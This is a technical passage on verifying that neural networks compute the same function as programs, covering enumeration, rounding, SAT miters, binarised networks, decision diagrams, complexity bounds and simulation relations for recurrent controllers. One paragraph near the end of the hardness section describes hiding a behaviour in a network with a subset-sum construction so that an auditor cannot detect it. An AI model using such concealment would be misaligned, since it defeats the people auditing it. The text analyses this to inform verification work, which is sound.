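| two single-precision numbers | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels | 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶³ years |
| images of 28 × 28 pixels with 8 bits each | 2⁶²⁷² ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | over 10¹⁸⁷⁴ years |

The second row is the domain of the binary adder from MIPS. Comparing that adder with its recurrent network on every pair would take about a second.

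More hardware would make a few of these times practical, because the work splits perfectly across machines. A thousand machines would check the three-token prompts in a day and a half and the ten-token strings in about two weeks. But a fourth token multiplies the number of GPT-2 prompts by 50,257, and the thousand machines would need two centuries. A million prompts a second is also optimistic for one machine, because GPT-2 has over a hundred million weights.

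Shrinking the domain is usually more effective. The exclusive-or network accepts any pair of single-precision numbers, which would take 585,000 years to check, but the claim about it concerns only four pairs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* similarly limits its claim about closing quotations to 1,280 prompts. If the inputs can have any length, the domain is infinite and no amount of hardware can check every input.

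### Making a domain finite by rounding

If a network has only a few inputs, one can make the domain small by rounding them before the network runs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for networks like those of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers had computed the system's advice as a two-gigabyte lookup table, which was too large for the aircraft, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate it in 2.4 megabytes. The table has entries only for certain distances, angles and speeds, so Jia and Rinard put a rounding step q in front of the network f. This step moves each input to the nearest value in the table, and the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x).

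Each network has five inputs. The table contains 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 values for each of two speeds, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. The data behind the original ACAS Xu networks isn't public, so Jia and Rinard trained their own two networks, one with five hidden layers of 50 units and one with seven hidden layers of 100. Evaluating every state on one processor core took 0.384 seconds for the small network and 0.866 seconds for the large one. The large network therefore ran at almost exactly the million evaluations a second assumed in the cost table.

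They also tested the safety property that the network should advise a strong left turn if an intruder is close by in a certain position, even if the previous advice was a weak right turn. Only 60 of the rounded states meet this description, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the network's outputs over whole ranges of inputs, needed 0.622 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one. The comparison slightly favors enumeration, because ReluVal also covered the unrounded inputs, which is a harder problem.

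The original lookup table is itself a simple program, so the same experiment also compares a network with a program, and the comparison is valid even though the program came first. Across all states, the small network chose the same action as the table 96.87% of the time and the large one 98.54%. They therefore disagreed with the table on roughly 27,000 and 12,600 states, respectively, so neither is decision equivalent to it. The percentages are exact for the grid, apart from rounding.

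The rounding step must be deployed with the network, and it added about 2% to the running time. The system also ignores differences between states that round to the same values. The 41 angles are nine degrees apart, so the system can treat two intruders the same way even if their angles differ by several degrees, and it rounds a speed of 120 to 100. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because earlier simulations had found that advice from the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. The loss of detail could be unacceptable in another application.

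The exclusive-or network shows how different f(q(x)) and f(x) can be. If q rounds each input to 0 or 1, four checks prove that N(q(x)) and P(q(x)) agree for every pair of real numbers x between 0 and 1. Rounding turns (0.6, 0.6) into (1, 1), for which the answer is 0, but without rounding N(0.6, 0.6) = 1.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which counts as answer 1. If the network is deployed without rounding, the proof covers only the four inputs whose values are already 0 or 1.

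Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the original ACAS Xu networks, with rounding applied, together with the motion of the two aircraft. They started from all possible collisions and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether any legal starting position led to one. They proved that the rounded system never collides when the aircraft that the networks guide flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They point out that the unrounded system could still be unsafe.

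A counterexample found in the rounded system is easier to carry over to the original than a proof, since one can replay it there. When Bak and Tran found a collision in the rounded system, they ran the same starting position on the original. If the original avoided the collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again. Over the full range of speeds, they usually found a real collision within a minute. Random simulation did far worse. When the height difference between the aircraft was changing, batches of 1.5 million random encounters averaged 0.07 collisions. One could look for disagreements between a network and an extracted program in the same way, by finding them on a coarse grid and replaying each one without the rounding.

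Exhaustive checking becomes impractical as the number of input variables grows. With five variables, halving the spacing between the values of each one multiplies the number of states by about 32, which is feasible a few times. With twenty variables and only ten values for each, there are 10²⁰ states, which would take about three million years to check at a million per second.

### One symbolic input instead of a list

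Enumeration only runs the two functions, while a solver works from their formulas and can therefore rule out many inputs at once. The joint encoding of N and P consists of a formula for each, with shared input variables and separate output variables n and p, plus the condition n ≠ p. For ε-equivalence, the condition becomes "n − p > ε or p − n > ε", and for decision equivalence it becomes that the highest-scoring answers differ. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the claim is proved.

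Suppose that N and P both take thirty bits and return 1 if any of them is 1. The domain has about a billion inputs. When the solver tries x₁ = 1, both formulas force the output to be 1, so n ≠ p is impossible, which rules out half the domain. Next it tries x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which rules out another quarter. After thirty such steps, only the input with no 1s is left. Modern solvers also work out which of their choices caused a contradiction and record them, so that they don't try the same combination again.

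Chip designers have used this approach for decades, because they need to know whether an optimised circuit still does what the original did. They connect both circuits to the same inputs and feed each pair of corresponding outputs into an exclusive-or gate, which returns 1 if the two bits differ. The combined circuit is called a "miter". The designs are equivalent if no input makes any of these gates return 1.

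In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build miters from designs in different languages, including C++, the machine-learning library PyTorch and plain lists of logic gates. In one example they compared a bubble sort in C++ with a hardware design for a bitonic sort, a different algorithm that makes many comparisons in parallel. The hardware sorts eight numbers, each eight bits long by default, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Checking them all at a million a second would take 585,000 years, but the solver proved the two designs equivalent.

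In another example, Zhu and colleagues compared a PyTorch operation with a circuit meant to implement it. The operation multiplies two pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products. The solver proved equivalence for an 8-bit output but found a counterexample when they widened the output to 32 bits, because the circuit extended the signs of its intermediate values and the PyTorch version did not. The eight bits 11111111 stand for −1 with sign extension and 255 without it. Carries in addition and multiplication only move upwards, so the lowest eight bits of the result are the same either way, and the 8-bit comparison succeeded. A proof of equivalence depends on which outputs are compared as well as on the domain.

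### Binarised networks

Miters work on bits, while most networks compute with real numbers. Some networks come close to being logic circuits, though. If every unit outputs only 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold, and the inputs are bits, the network is a Boolean function even if its weights are real numbers. Here is a version of the exclusive-or network with the untidy weights of N′:

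- h₁ = 1 if 1.02x₁ + 0.99x₂ ≥ 0.5, and otherwise 0;
- h₂ = 1 if 1.02x₁ + 0.99x₂ ≥ 1.5, and otherwise 0;
- the output is 1 if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.5, and otherwise 0.

When the inputs are bits, h₁ is "x₁ or x₂" and h₂ is "x₁ and x₂", so the output is "x₁ or x₂, but not both". This matches P exactly, whereas N′ was off by up to 0.02. Because of the thresholds, small errors in the weights don't change the output, and any two weights between 0.75 and 1.49 would give the same function. Exact equivalence is a realistic goal for networks of this kind.

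A binarised network restricts most of its weights to +1 and −1 as well. People use such networks on phones and small devices because they save memory and computing time. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) translate binarised networks into Boolean formulas without approximation, and describe this as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network.

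The translation works because a unit in such a network only counts how many of its inputs match their weights. Inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, so the product of an input and its weight is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The weighted sum therefore depends only on the number of matches, and the unit outputs +1 if that number is at least some threshold D. The unit also has a few real-valued parameters that shift and scale the sum, but they only affect the threshold. Since the number of matches is a whole number, one can round the threshold up to a whole number without changing the output. In one of the paper's examples, a unit with two weights and five real-valued parameters reduces to the formula "x₁ or not x₂".

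To express "at least D of n inputs match" in logic, Narodytska and colleagues use a counter. They introduce a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i inputs match. This happens in one of two ways:

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (input i matches and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

A unit with 100 inputs and a threshold of 60 needs about 6,000 of these variables, while a table of its input combinations would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

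To check whether two networks are equivalent, they take the formulas of both, give them the same image as input and require different labels. One of the formulas could also come from a program. They note that Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently developed a Boolean encoding of binarised networks and used miters as an intermediate step.

Narodytska and colleagues tested the encoding on robustness, or whether a small change to a given image can change its label. With changes of at most 1 to each pixel value, their SAT solver settled 180 of 200 cases on handwritten digits. Such results are encouraging for equivalence but don't transfer directly, because proving equivalence means comparing two functions on every image rather than checking one network around a single image.

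### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

A solver starts again with each new question. Translating the network once into a suitable form, such as an ordered binary decision diagram, makes many questions easy to answer. This diagram is a flow chart that tests the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Branches that behave identically from some point on share the rest of the chart. For exclusive-or, the diagram tests x₁ and then tests x₂ on each of the two resulting branches, for a total of three tests.

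Sharing keeps the diagrams small. For example, the exclusive-or of 256 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Computing it only requires remembering whether the count so far is odd or even, so the diagram has one test for the first bit and two for each later bit, or 511 tests for 2²⁵⁶ inputs. After all possible merges, each function has exactly one diagram for a given order of the bits. To prove that the network and the program are equivalent, one therefore compiles both into diagrams and checks that the diagrams are identical.

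Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled small image classifiers this way, using sentential decision diagrams, a generalisation that can be exponentially smaller. Their networks distinguish two digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, using two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter all over the image) and one final unit. They trained each network with smooth activation functions and then replaced these with thresholds, so the diagram is exact for the network with thresholds, not for the one they trained. They compiled each unit separately and then combined the results, working from the inputs to the output.

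| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

Each of these diagrams gives the network's answer on all 2²⁵⁶ images. The two networks for 1 and 2 had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over all possible images, it takes 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's. The networks therefore compute different functions, even though their accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points.

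One can also combine the diagrams of N and P into a diagram of the inputs on which they differ, then count those inputs in time proportional to the new diagram's size. This gives the exact disagreement rate for uniformly random images, which an ordinary SAT solver can't provide because it stops at the first counterexample. The rate may mean little for realistic images, because nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise.

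The weak point is the diagram's size, which depends heavily on the precision of the weights. A single unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so after reading some of the inputs, only the sum so far matters. If the weights are whole numbers, the sum of their absolute values, W, limits the number of possible sums, and Shi and colleagues show that a diagram for n inputs needs at most on the order of n × W nodes. Multiplying decimal weights by a power of ten turns them into whole numbers, so each extra digit makes W ten times as large.

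They tried this on single units with 256 inputs. The average accuracy at telling 0 from 1 was about 97.8% with one-digit weights and 98.6% with two-digit weights. With five-digit weights, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Keeping the weights short causes only a small loss of accuracy, but the shortened network computes a different function, so a proof about the original must also link the original weights to the shortened ones.

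*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) later used compilation to score how much each input contributed to an answer. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) cites BDD4BNN, which analyses binarised networks with decision diagrams, and QVIP, which uses integer linear programming for quantised networks, whose numbers have only a few bits. QEBVerif verifies bounds on the error that quantisation introduces, a form of ε-equivalence.

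### Why no method is fast in general

Solvers and diagrams can both take exponential time, and there is reason to think no method will avoid this on every network. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) prove in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is at least as hard as subset-sum, the problem of determining whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target.

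They turn each instance of the problem into a tiny network. Let the numbers be v₁, …, v_d, and let the input bit xᵢ be 1 if the selection includes vᵢ. The sum of the selection is S = v₁x₁ + … + v_dx_d. With one parameter of their construction set to 2, the network is

G(x) = ReLU(S − T + 1) + ReLU(S − T − 1) − 2·ReLU(S − T).

S is a whole number, so there are three cases.

- If S is at most T − 1, all three ReLUs are 0, and so is G.
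- If S = T, the ReLUs are 1, 0 and 0, so G is 1.
- If S is at least T + 1, then G = (S − T + 1) + (S − T − 1) − 2(S − T) = 0.

G therefore returns 1 exactly when the selection adds up to T. It is equivalent to the program `return 0` if no selection adds up to T, and any selection that does is a counterexample. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9, there are eight selections.

| Selection | S | G with T = 14 | G with T = 13 |
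|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 9 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

With T = 14, the network and `return 0` differ on the input (0, 1, 1). With T = 13, they are equivalent on {0, 1}³. A fast method for checking equivalence would therefore solve subset sum quickly. Subset sum is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

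The hard instances of subset sum contain large numbers. If the numbers are small, one can go through the list and track which sums are reachable, as the decision diagram for a single unit does. Networks with low-precision weights are not always easy, however, because larger networks can encode other hard problems. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 can check whether a condition such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" holds, and a final unit can check that all the conditions hold. Comparing this network with `return 0` decides whether any input satisfies every condition, which is the SAT problem.

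The difficulty also depends on the program. G is hard to compare with `return 0`, but suppose the extracted program is

`return 1 if 3*x1 + 5*x2 + 9*x3 == T else 0`

The three cases above prove that G equals this program. The same argument works for a list of a thousand numbers, and it doesn't require finding out whether any selection reaches T. So a program that follows the network's computation can be far easier to verify than a shorter one, even if both are correct. The shorter program relies on the sum never equaling T, so its proof has to establish that.

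Jagielski and colleagues also consider the case where one can run the network but not read its weights. They construct networks that return 0 everywhere except in one small box of inputs, which can be anywhere. If each input coordinate has 256 possible values and the box constrains k coordinates, finding it takes up to about 256ᵏ runs, or 4.3 billion for k = 4. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about algorithms. However, anyone who can read the weights can see where the box is.

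Subset sum uses inputs of 0 or 1, and allowing real-valued inputs would make that problem easy. With T = 13, the input (1, 0.2, 1) gives S = 3 + 1 + 9 = 13, and G returns 1. But checking equivalence can still be hard when inputs are real. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and this also holds on domains of real numbers. They start from the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has any input for which its output satisfies given linear constraints, which was already known to be NP-complete. They then build a second network that consists of the original plus an encoding of the constraints. The two networks differ by ε or more exactly when some input leads to an output that satisfies the constraints, so a method for deciding ε-equivalence would also solve the original problem.

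### Trained networks and the worst case

These results concern the worst case. Somebody designed G to be difficult, but most networks trained for ordinary tasks may be easier. SAT solvers are a good precedent, since they routinely handle enormous formulas from chip design even though SAT is NP-complete.

Teuber and colleagues' experiments support the reply up to a point. Their tool follows whole regions of inputs through both networks and splits a region whenever a ReLU is on in one part and off in the other. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so comparing it with a retrained copy of the same size involves 600. These could in principle produce 2⁶⁰⁰ on/off combinations, but the number of splits usually stays far below the worst case. The tool proved ε-equivalence with ε = 0.05 for two ACAS Xu networks and their retrained copies in 167 and 327 seconds. For smaller copies of the same two networks,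 it took 85 and 109 seconds.

Better algorithms also made a large difference, although they don't change the worst case. On nine test problems, the first version of the tool took 54,390 seconds in total and the best practical version took 1,553 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also simulated a version that started with the right level of splitting for each region, and it took 635 seconds.

The tool found counterexamples even more easily. With a two-minute limit per region, it found one in 890 of 900 regions known to contain a disagreement. An older tool based on mixed-integer programming found 305.

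But these successes depended on favourable conditions. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and the proofs covered only selected regions of the input space. Teuber and colleagues chose regions that were hard for the first version of their tool, but they trained the copies so that equivalence was likely to hold there. Running time tended to rise as the region grew and as ε shrank. The older tool failed to finish within three hours on three of the four ACAS Xu comparisons. Its successes were on small problems, such as a pair of networks for 8 × 8 images with 84 ReLUs between them.

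The evidence supports the reply for networks with a few hundred ReLUs and few inputs, and for very small networks with larger inputs. I don't think it justifies much confidence about networks with millions of units, because these experiments don't show how the number of splits grows at that scale.

The reply also assumes that nobody tried to make the network hard to analyse. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could pick a hundred large numbers, set T to the sum of a secret subset of them, and add the resulting G to an otherwise ordinary network. An auditor comparing this network with a program that lacks the behaviour would have to solve the subset-sum problem to find the difference, even if the solver handles ordinary networks quickly.

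## From finitely many steps to inputs of every length

Recurrent networks can read inputs of any length, so checking every input is impossible. A finite proof may still exist, because the network processes a long input by repeating one step. If each step of the network matches a step of the program in every situation that can arise, the two agree on inputs of every length. The hard part is finding out which situations can arise.

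### Agreement on short inputs

Running parity is a small example. The program reads bits one at a time and reports after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd:

```python
state = 0
for bit in bits:
    state = state ^ bit
    print(state)
```

The exclusive-or network becomes a recurrent network for this task if one feeds its output back in as its first input. For the untidy network N′, with its weights of 1.02 and 0.99, this gives

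hₜ = N′(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0,

and the answer after each bit is hₜ rounded to 0 or 1.

On exact bits, one step of N′ is off by at most 0.02, and it multiplies any error already in h by at most 1.02. After t steps the error is therefore at most 1.02^t − 1. This stays below 0.5 for t up to 20, so the network and the program agree on all 2,097,150 strings of one to twenty bits.

Now feed the network two 1s and then a long run of zeros.

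| Input so far | h | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 11 and 100 zeros | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 11 and 300 zeros | 0.076 | 0 |
| 11 and 396 zeros | 0.509 | 0 |

Each zero multiplies h by 1.02, and after 396 zeros h rounds to 1. So the two functions agree on every string of up to twenty bits but differ on a string of 398 bits.

For finite-state machines, checking short strings is enough to prove equivalence, provided one knows how many states there are. If two automata with m and n states accept the same strings up to length m + n − 2, they accept the same strings of every length. To prove this, one pools the states of both machines and sorts them into two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each round then splits any group in which two states move to different groups on the same symbol. After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when starting from either gives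 the same result on every string of up to k symbols. Every round either adds a group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will. The pool starts with two groups and can't have more than m + n, so the splitting ends within m + n − 2 rounds. To compare the parity program with a three-state rival, one would check the 15 strings of up to three bits.

A network on a real computer also has finitely many states, because each number in its hidden state has a fixed number of bits. But a hidden state of 15 single-precision numbers can take up to 2⁴⁸⁰ values, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. The bound on string length is then about as large, and enumerating every string is already hopeless at a few dozen symbols. Even the parity network, whose hidden state is a single number, could have 2³² states, which puts the bound at over four billion bits.

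### Matching states instead of strings

A better method compares the two machines state by state. A simulation relation is a set R of pairs, each made up of a network state and a program state, that meets three conditions:

- the two starting states form a pair in R;
- from any pair in R, the network and the program give the same output on every input symbol;
- from any pair in R, their next states form a pair in R again.

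The first condition ensures that the machines start in matching states. The other two ensure that whenever the machines are in matching states and read the same symbol, their outputs are equal and their next states also match. By induction, their outputs agree on inputs of every length.

For the clean network N, the relation contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). With two possible bits, there are four cases.

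| Network state, program state | Bit | Network's next state | Program's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | N(0, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | N(0, 1) = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | N(1, 0) = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | N(1, 1) = 0 | 0 |

The same four rows that proved N equivalent to exclusive-or on {0, 1}² also prove that the recurrent network and the parity program agree on every string, however long.

The hidden state of N′ takes many values, so a relation would have to pair a range of values near 0 with program state 0 and a range near 1 with program state 1. The upper range works, since an input of 0 always takes a value between 0.98 and 1 to another value between 0.98 and 1. The lower range has to include 0.0002, so it must also include 0.000204, and so on upwards past 0.5. No such relation therefore exists, and following these growing values leads to the counterexample.

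Rounding h to 0 or 1 after every step would fix N′. It would then match exclusive-or on all four pairs of bits, so the relation {(0, 0), (1, 1)} would work again despite the inexact weights. The thresholds in a binarised network also prevent drift, which is possible only if a continuous value passes from one step to the next.

A relation can pair several network states with one program state, or the reverse, so the two machines don't need the same number of states. It only has to cover the situations that occur in valid runs, which matters a great deal for larger machines.

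### Extraction by queries

To use a simulation relation, one first needs a program. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, obtain one with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular string, and can be answered by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether the current automaton is right and, if it is not, returns a counterexample. Answering an equivalence query exactly would mean deciding whether the automaton computes the same function as the network, which is the problem this report is about.

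Weiss and colleagues answer L*'s equivalence query approximately. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a second, rough automaton for the network. Then they compare it with the automaton from L*. If the two disagree on a string, they run the network on that string. If L*'s automaton is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and they split one. The procedure stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

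This is an effective way to find errors, and it turned up short strings that networks with perfect test scores misclassified. But when the procedure stops, it has shown only that two approximations of the network agree. The rough automaton follows a single hidden state from each region, and another hidden state in the same region may behave differently later.

The recurrent N′ shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the two regions are "h up to 0.5" and "h above 0.5". The exploration starts at h = 0, where reading a 0 leaves h unchanged. Reading a 1 moves h to 0.99. From there, a 0 keeps h in the upper region, and another 1 moves it to 0.0002. That value is in the lower region, which the procedure has already explored from h = 0, so it doesn't explore from 0.0002. The resulting rough automaton is the parity machine. L* also produces the parity machine, so the extraction ends and returns it,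 although its output differs from the network's on a string of 398 bits.

No improvement to the procedure could make it reliable for every network, at least in exact arithmetic. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that it is undecidable whether a ReLU recurrent network, used as a language model, is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. This is because an exact number can have any number of digits, so even a small hidden state can serve as unlimited memory. In floating-point arithmetic the network has finitely many states, which makes the question decidable, but this only gives a bound like m + n − 2. Undecidability rules out a method that works for all pairs, but it may still be possible to prove equivalence for a particular network and program.

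### A controller on an unbounded grid

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) carry out such proofs for algorithms that need unlimited memory. They place the memory outside the network, in an endless two-dimensional grid. A small recurrent network, the controller, occupies one cell at a time. At every step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. For addition, the grid starts with a sum such as 101+11 in one row and should end with only the result.

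The controller's hidden state h is a list of numbers, and every symbol x has three matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. After reading x, the controller writes the symbol with the highest score in B[x]h, makes the move with the highest score in C[x]h, and replaces h with A[x]h, without an activation function.

For each task, Papazov and colleagues hand-wrote an expert, a finite-state machine that carries out a known algorithm on the grid. The network trains on traces of the expert's work, which record what the expert read, wrote and did next but not its internal state. For binary addition, 25 traces of sums with at most three digits per number were enough for the best networks to pass every test up to 5,000 digits. Adding two numbers that each consist of 5,000 ones takes 50,070,010 steps, and every write and move has to be right.

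Another expert is an interpreter for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. Its grid contains a machine's encoded rules and input, and the expert carries out the rules. Three movable markers let it jump between the rules and the data. A network with 15 hidden numbers and 4,335 parameters learned this from 75 traces, covering five machines and inputs of at most five symbols. It then handled inputs of 500 symbols for all ten kinds of machine in the test, including five that were not in the training traces.

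**Impostors.** A network with such a record could still have learned the wrong algorithm. Papazov and colleagues construct two impostor controllers to show how little the training data rules out. The expert for binary addition has 11 states. The impostor has 14 and uses the extra three to count the digits of the left-hand number. It does exactly what the expert does if there are at most three digits, but stops at the fourth. Given 1111+1, it halts on its fourth step and leaves the sum unchanged, while the expert goes on to write 10000. The two controllers produce identical traces on all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits, so even a training set containing every such pair couldn't distinguish them. For multiplication, the expert has 32 states and the impostor has 38. This impostor matches the expert on everything up to five digits and stops at the sixth.

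Longer tests would expose both of these impostors, but a larger impostor can be built to pass tests of any given length. An impostor that counts to 5,000 needs 5,000 extra states, and it would pass every addition test that Papazov and colleagues ran. Training does seem to avoid such solutions, since in each task, five of six networks with more than enough room for the small impostor reached the longest test length. This is reassuring about training in general, but it doesn't prove anything about any particular network.

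For any two finite-state machines, one can calculate a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to length L implies agreement on all inputs. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every pair of controllers on the grid.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given Turing machine ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Given a Turing machine and an input for it, we can build two controllers that, on an input z, both simulate as many steps of the machine as z has symbols. The controllers write and move identically throughout, but they finish with different final actions if the simulated machine halts within those steps. Otherwise, they finish in the same way. The two controllers therefore agree on every input exactly when the Turing machine never halts. Each of their runs ends, so anyone who could calculate L could find out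 whether the Turing machine halts by running both controllers on all inputs up to that length.

The bound of m + n − 2 is consistent with this because it applies to machines that read a string somebody else has chosen, whereas a controller on the grid determines what it reads next by writing and moving. Two controllers can have completely different rules for a sequence of symbols that neither ever reads.

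### Two ways to extract the machine

The first of Papazov and colleagues' extraction methods groups similar hidden states. They run the trained network on sample inputs, record its hidden states, and link any two that are closer than some threshold. Each connected cluster becomes a state of the new machine, and the recorded steps become its transitions. If hidden states in one cluster produce different actions on the same symbol, the threshold was too large, so they halve it and start again. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to several clusters, they merge those destination clusters. The resulting machine reproduces every recorded run but has no rule for combinations of state and symbol that never occurred.

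The other method needs a network whose matrices contain probabilities. Each column of A[x] gives the probability of each next state, and the columns of B[x] and C[x] do the same for writes and moves. After normal training, Papazov and colleagues train for another 5,000 updates with a growing penalty on columns that spread their probability over several entries. By the end, each column has nearly all its probability on one entry, and choosing that entry in every column gives a finite-state machine.

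For binary addition, clustering produced a machine with 22 states and sharpening produced one with 17, while the expert has 11. Neither machine is a copy of the expert, so proving either equivalent to it requires a simulation relation.

### The eight proofs

Papazov and colleagues prove for eight extracted machines that they take the same actions as the expert on every valid input.

| Task | Method | States | Pairs in the relation | Local checks |
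|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary addition | clustering | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| binary addition | sharpening | 17 | 30 | 52 |
| binary multiplication | clustering | 61 | 67 | 130 |
| binary multiplication | sharpening | 52 | 109 | 201 |
| decimal addition | clustering | 52 | 60 | 266 |
| decimal multiplication | clustering | 182 | 208 | 1,509 |
| interpreter | clustering | 44 | 96 | 160 |
| interpreter | sharpening | 28 | 93 | 162 |

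A local check takes one pair of states from the relation and one symbol that the machines could read at that point. It tests whether both machines write the same symbol, make the same move, and enter states that are also a pair in the relation. If so, the two grids stay identical, so both machines read the same symbol next, and the induction works as it did for running parity.

The difficulty is working out which symbols the machines could read. The expert for addition processes the right-hand number from its last digit onwards. It picks up a digit, carries it left along the row below until it meets a marker, adds it to the digit above the marker and deals with any carry. The clustered machine lacks many rules, and the proof has to show that no valid sum ever needs a missing one. Papazov and colleagues therefore split the expert's 11 states into 27 phases, each of which combines a state with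 some information about the surrounding cells. For example, if the right-hand number has n digits, the digit being picked up always lies n + 1 columns from the marker. That distance is at least two, so the first two cells on the way are blank, and the extracted machine needs no rule for any other symbol there. In the phase for the return after a carry, a single expert state pairs with two states of the clustered machine.

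Scripts perform the local checks, and the arguments about which symbols can occur are ordinary written mathematics. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues say they verified the arguments themselves. The paper is a preprint, and no independent referee has confirmed the proofs yet.

The theorem about the clustered interpreter excludes empty inputs for the simulated machine and would be false if it included them. None of the recorded runs began on a blank cell, so the extracted machine has no rule for its first step there. The sharpened interpreter has a rule for every symbol and handles the empty input correctly.

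### From the extracted machine back to the network

All eight proofs compare the extracted machine with the expert. They establish, without further assumptions, that the program is correct (P = T), but not that the network computes the same function as the program. To show that, Papazov and colleagues need one of two assumptions about the network, and they support both only with experiments.

For clustered machines, the assumption is graph stability, which means that adding any further run of the network to the sample would leave the extracted machine unchanged. Equivalence follows almost immediately, because a machine that doesn't change when a run is added must already contain every action in that run. The argument is valid, but the assumption is very close to the conclusion.

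The evidence for it is that the machines stopped changing as the sample grew. The machine for binary addition stopped changing after 4 of 100 runs. The one for decimal multiplication last changed around run 1,870 of 2,000, so only about 130 runs followed without a change. The recurrent N′ would also look stable on strings of up to twenty bits, with its hidden states in two tight clusters.

For sharpened machines, the assumption is bounded leakage, and it involves more actual work. If the network were exactly in state q, its hidden state would be a list e_q with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The real hidden state h deviates from this list, and the leakage is the sum of the absolute deviations over all positions. The assumption is that the leakage never exceeds some ε, on any valid input and after any number of steps, and that

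μ > ε + 2ρ.

Here μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the hidden state is exactly e_q, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. (This ε limits the deviation of the hidden state, not of the outputs as in ε-equivalence.)

Suppose there are two states and two symbols to write. In the first state the scores of the symbols are 0.97 and 0.03, and in the second they are 0.04 and 0.96. The leads are 0.94 and 0.92, so μ is 0.92. Now let the hidden state be (0.9, 0.1) when it should be (1, 0). The leakage is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The scores become

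- 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.877 for the first symbol;
- 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.123 for the second.

The lead has dropped from 0.94 to 0.754, a loss of 0.186. In general the loss can't exceed the leakage, because a deviation of d in one position changes the lead by d times the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1 in absolute value. Rounding can reduce the lead by another 2ρ, as in the margin lemma, whereas the leakage counts only once because ε already adds up the deviations of all positions. The remaining lead is at least μ − ε − 2ρ. If this is positive, the network chooses the right action, the grid changes as it should, and the induction continues. With ρ = 0.01, the example satisfies the condition, since 0.92 > 0.2 + 0.02.

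One can compute μ from the matrices, but nobody has proved a bound on the leakage. After sharpening, the largest entry in every column of the two arithmetic controllers is above 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A step can therefore move up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability to wrong states, which adds twice that amount to the leakage. If none of this probability returned to the right state, the leakage could reach 1 after about four million steps, and the longest addition test takes fifty million. Some networks completed tests of that length even before sharpening, so the probability presumably does return, but a proof would have to show that it always does.

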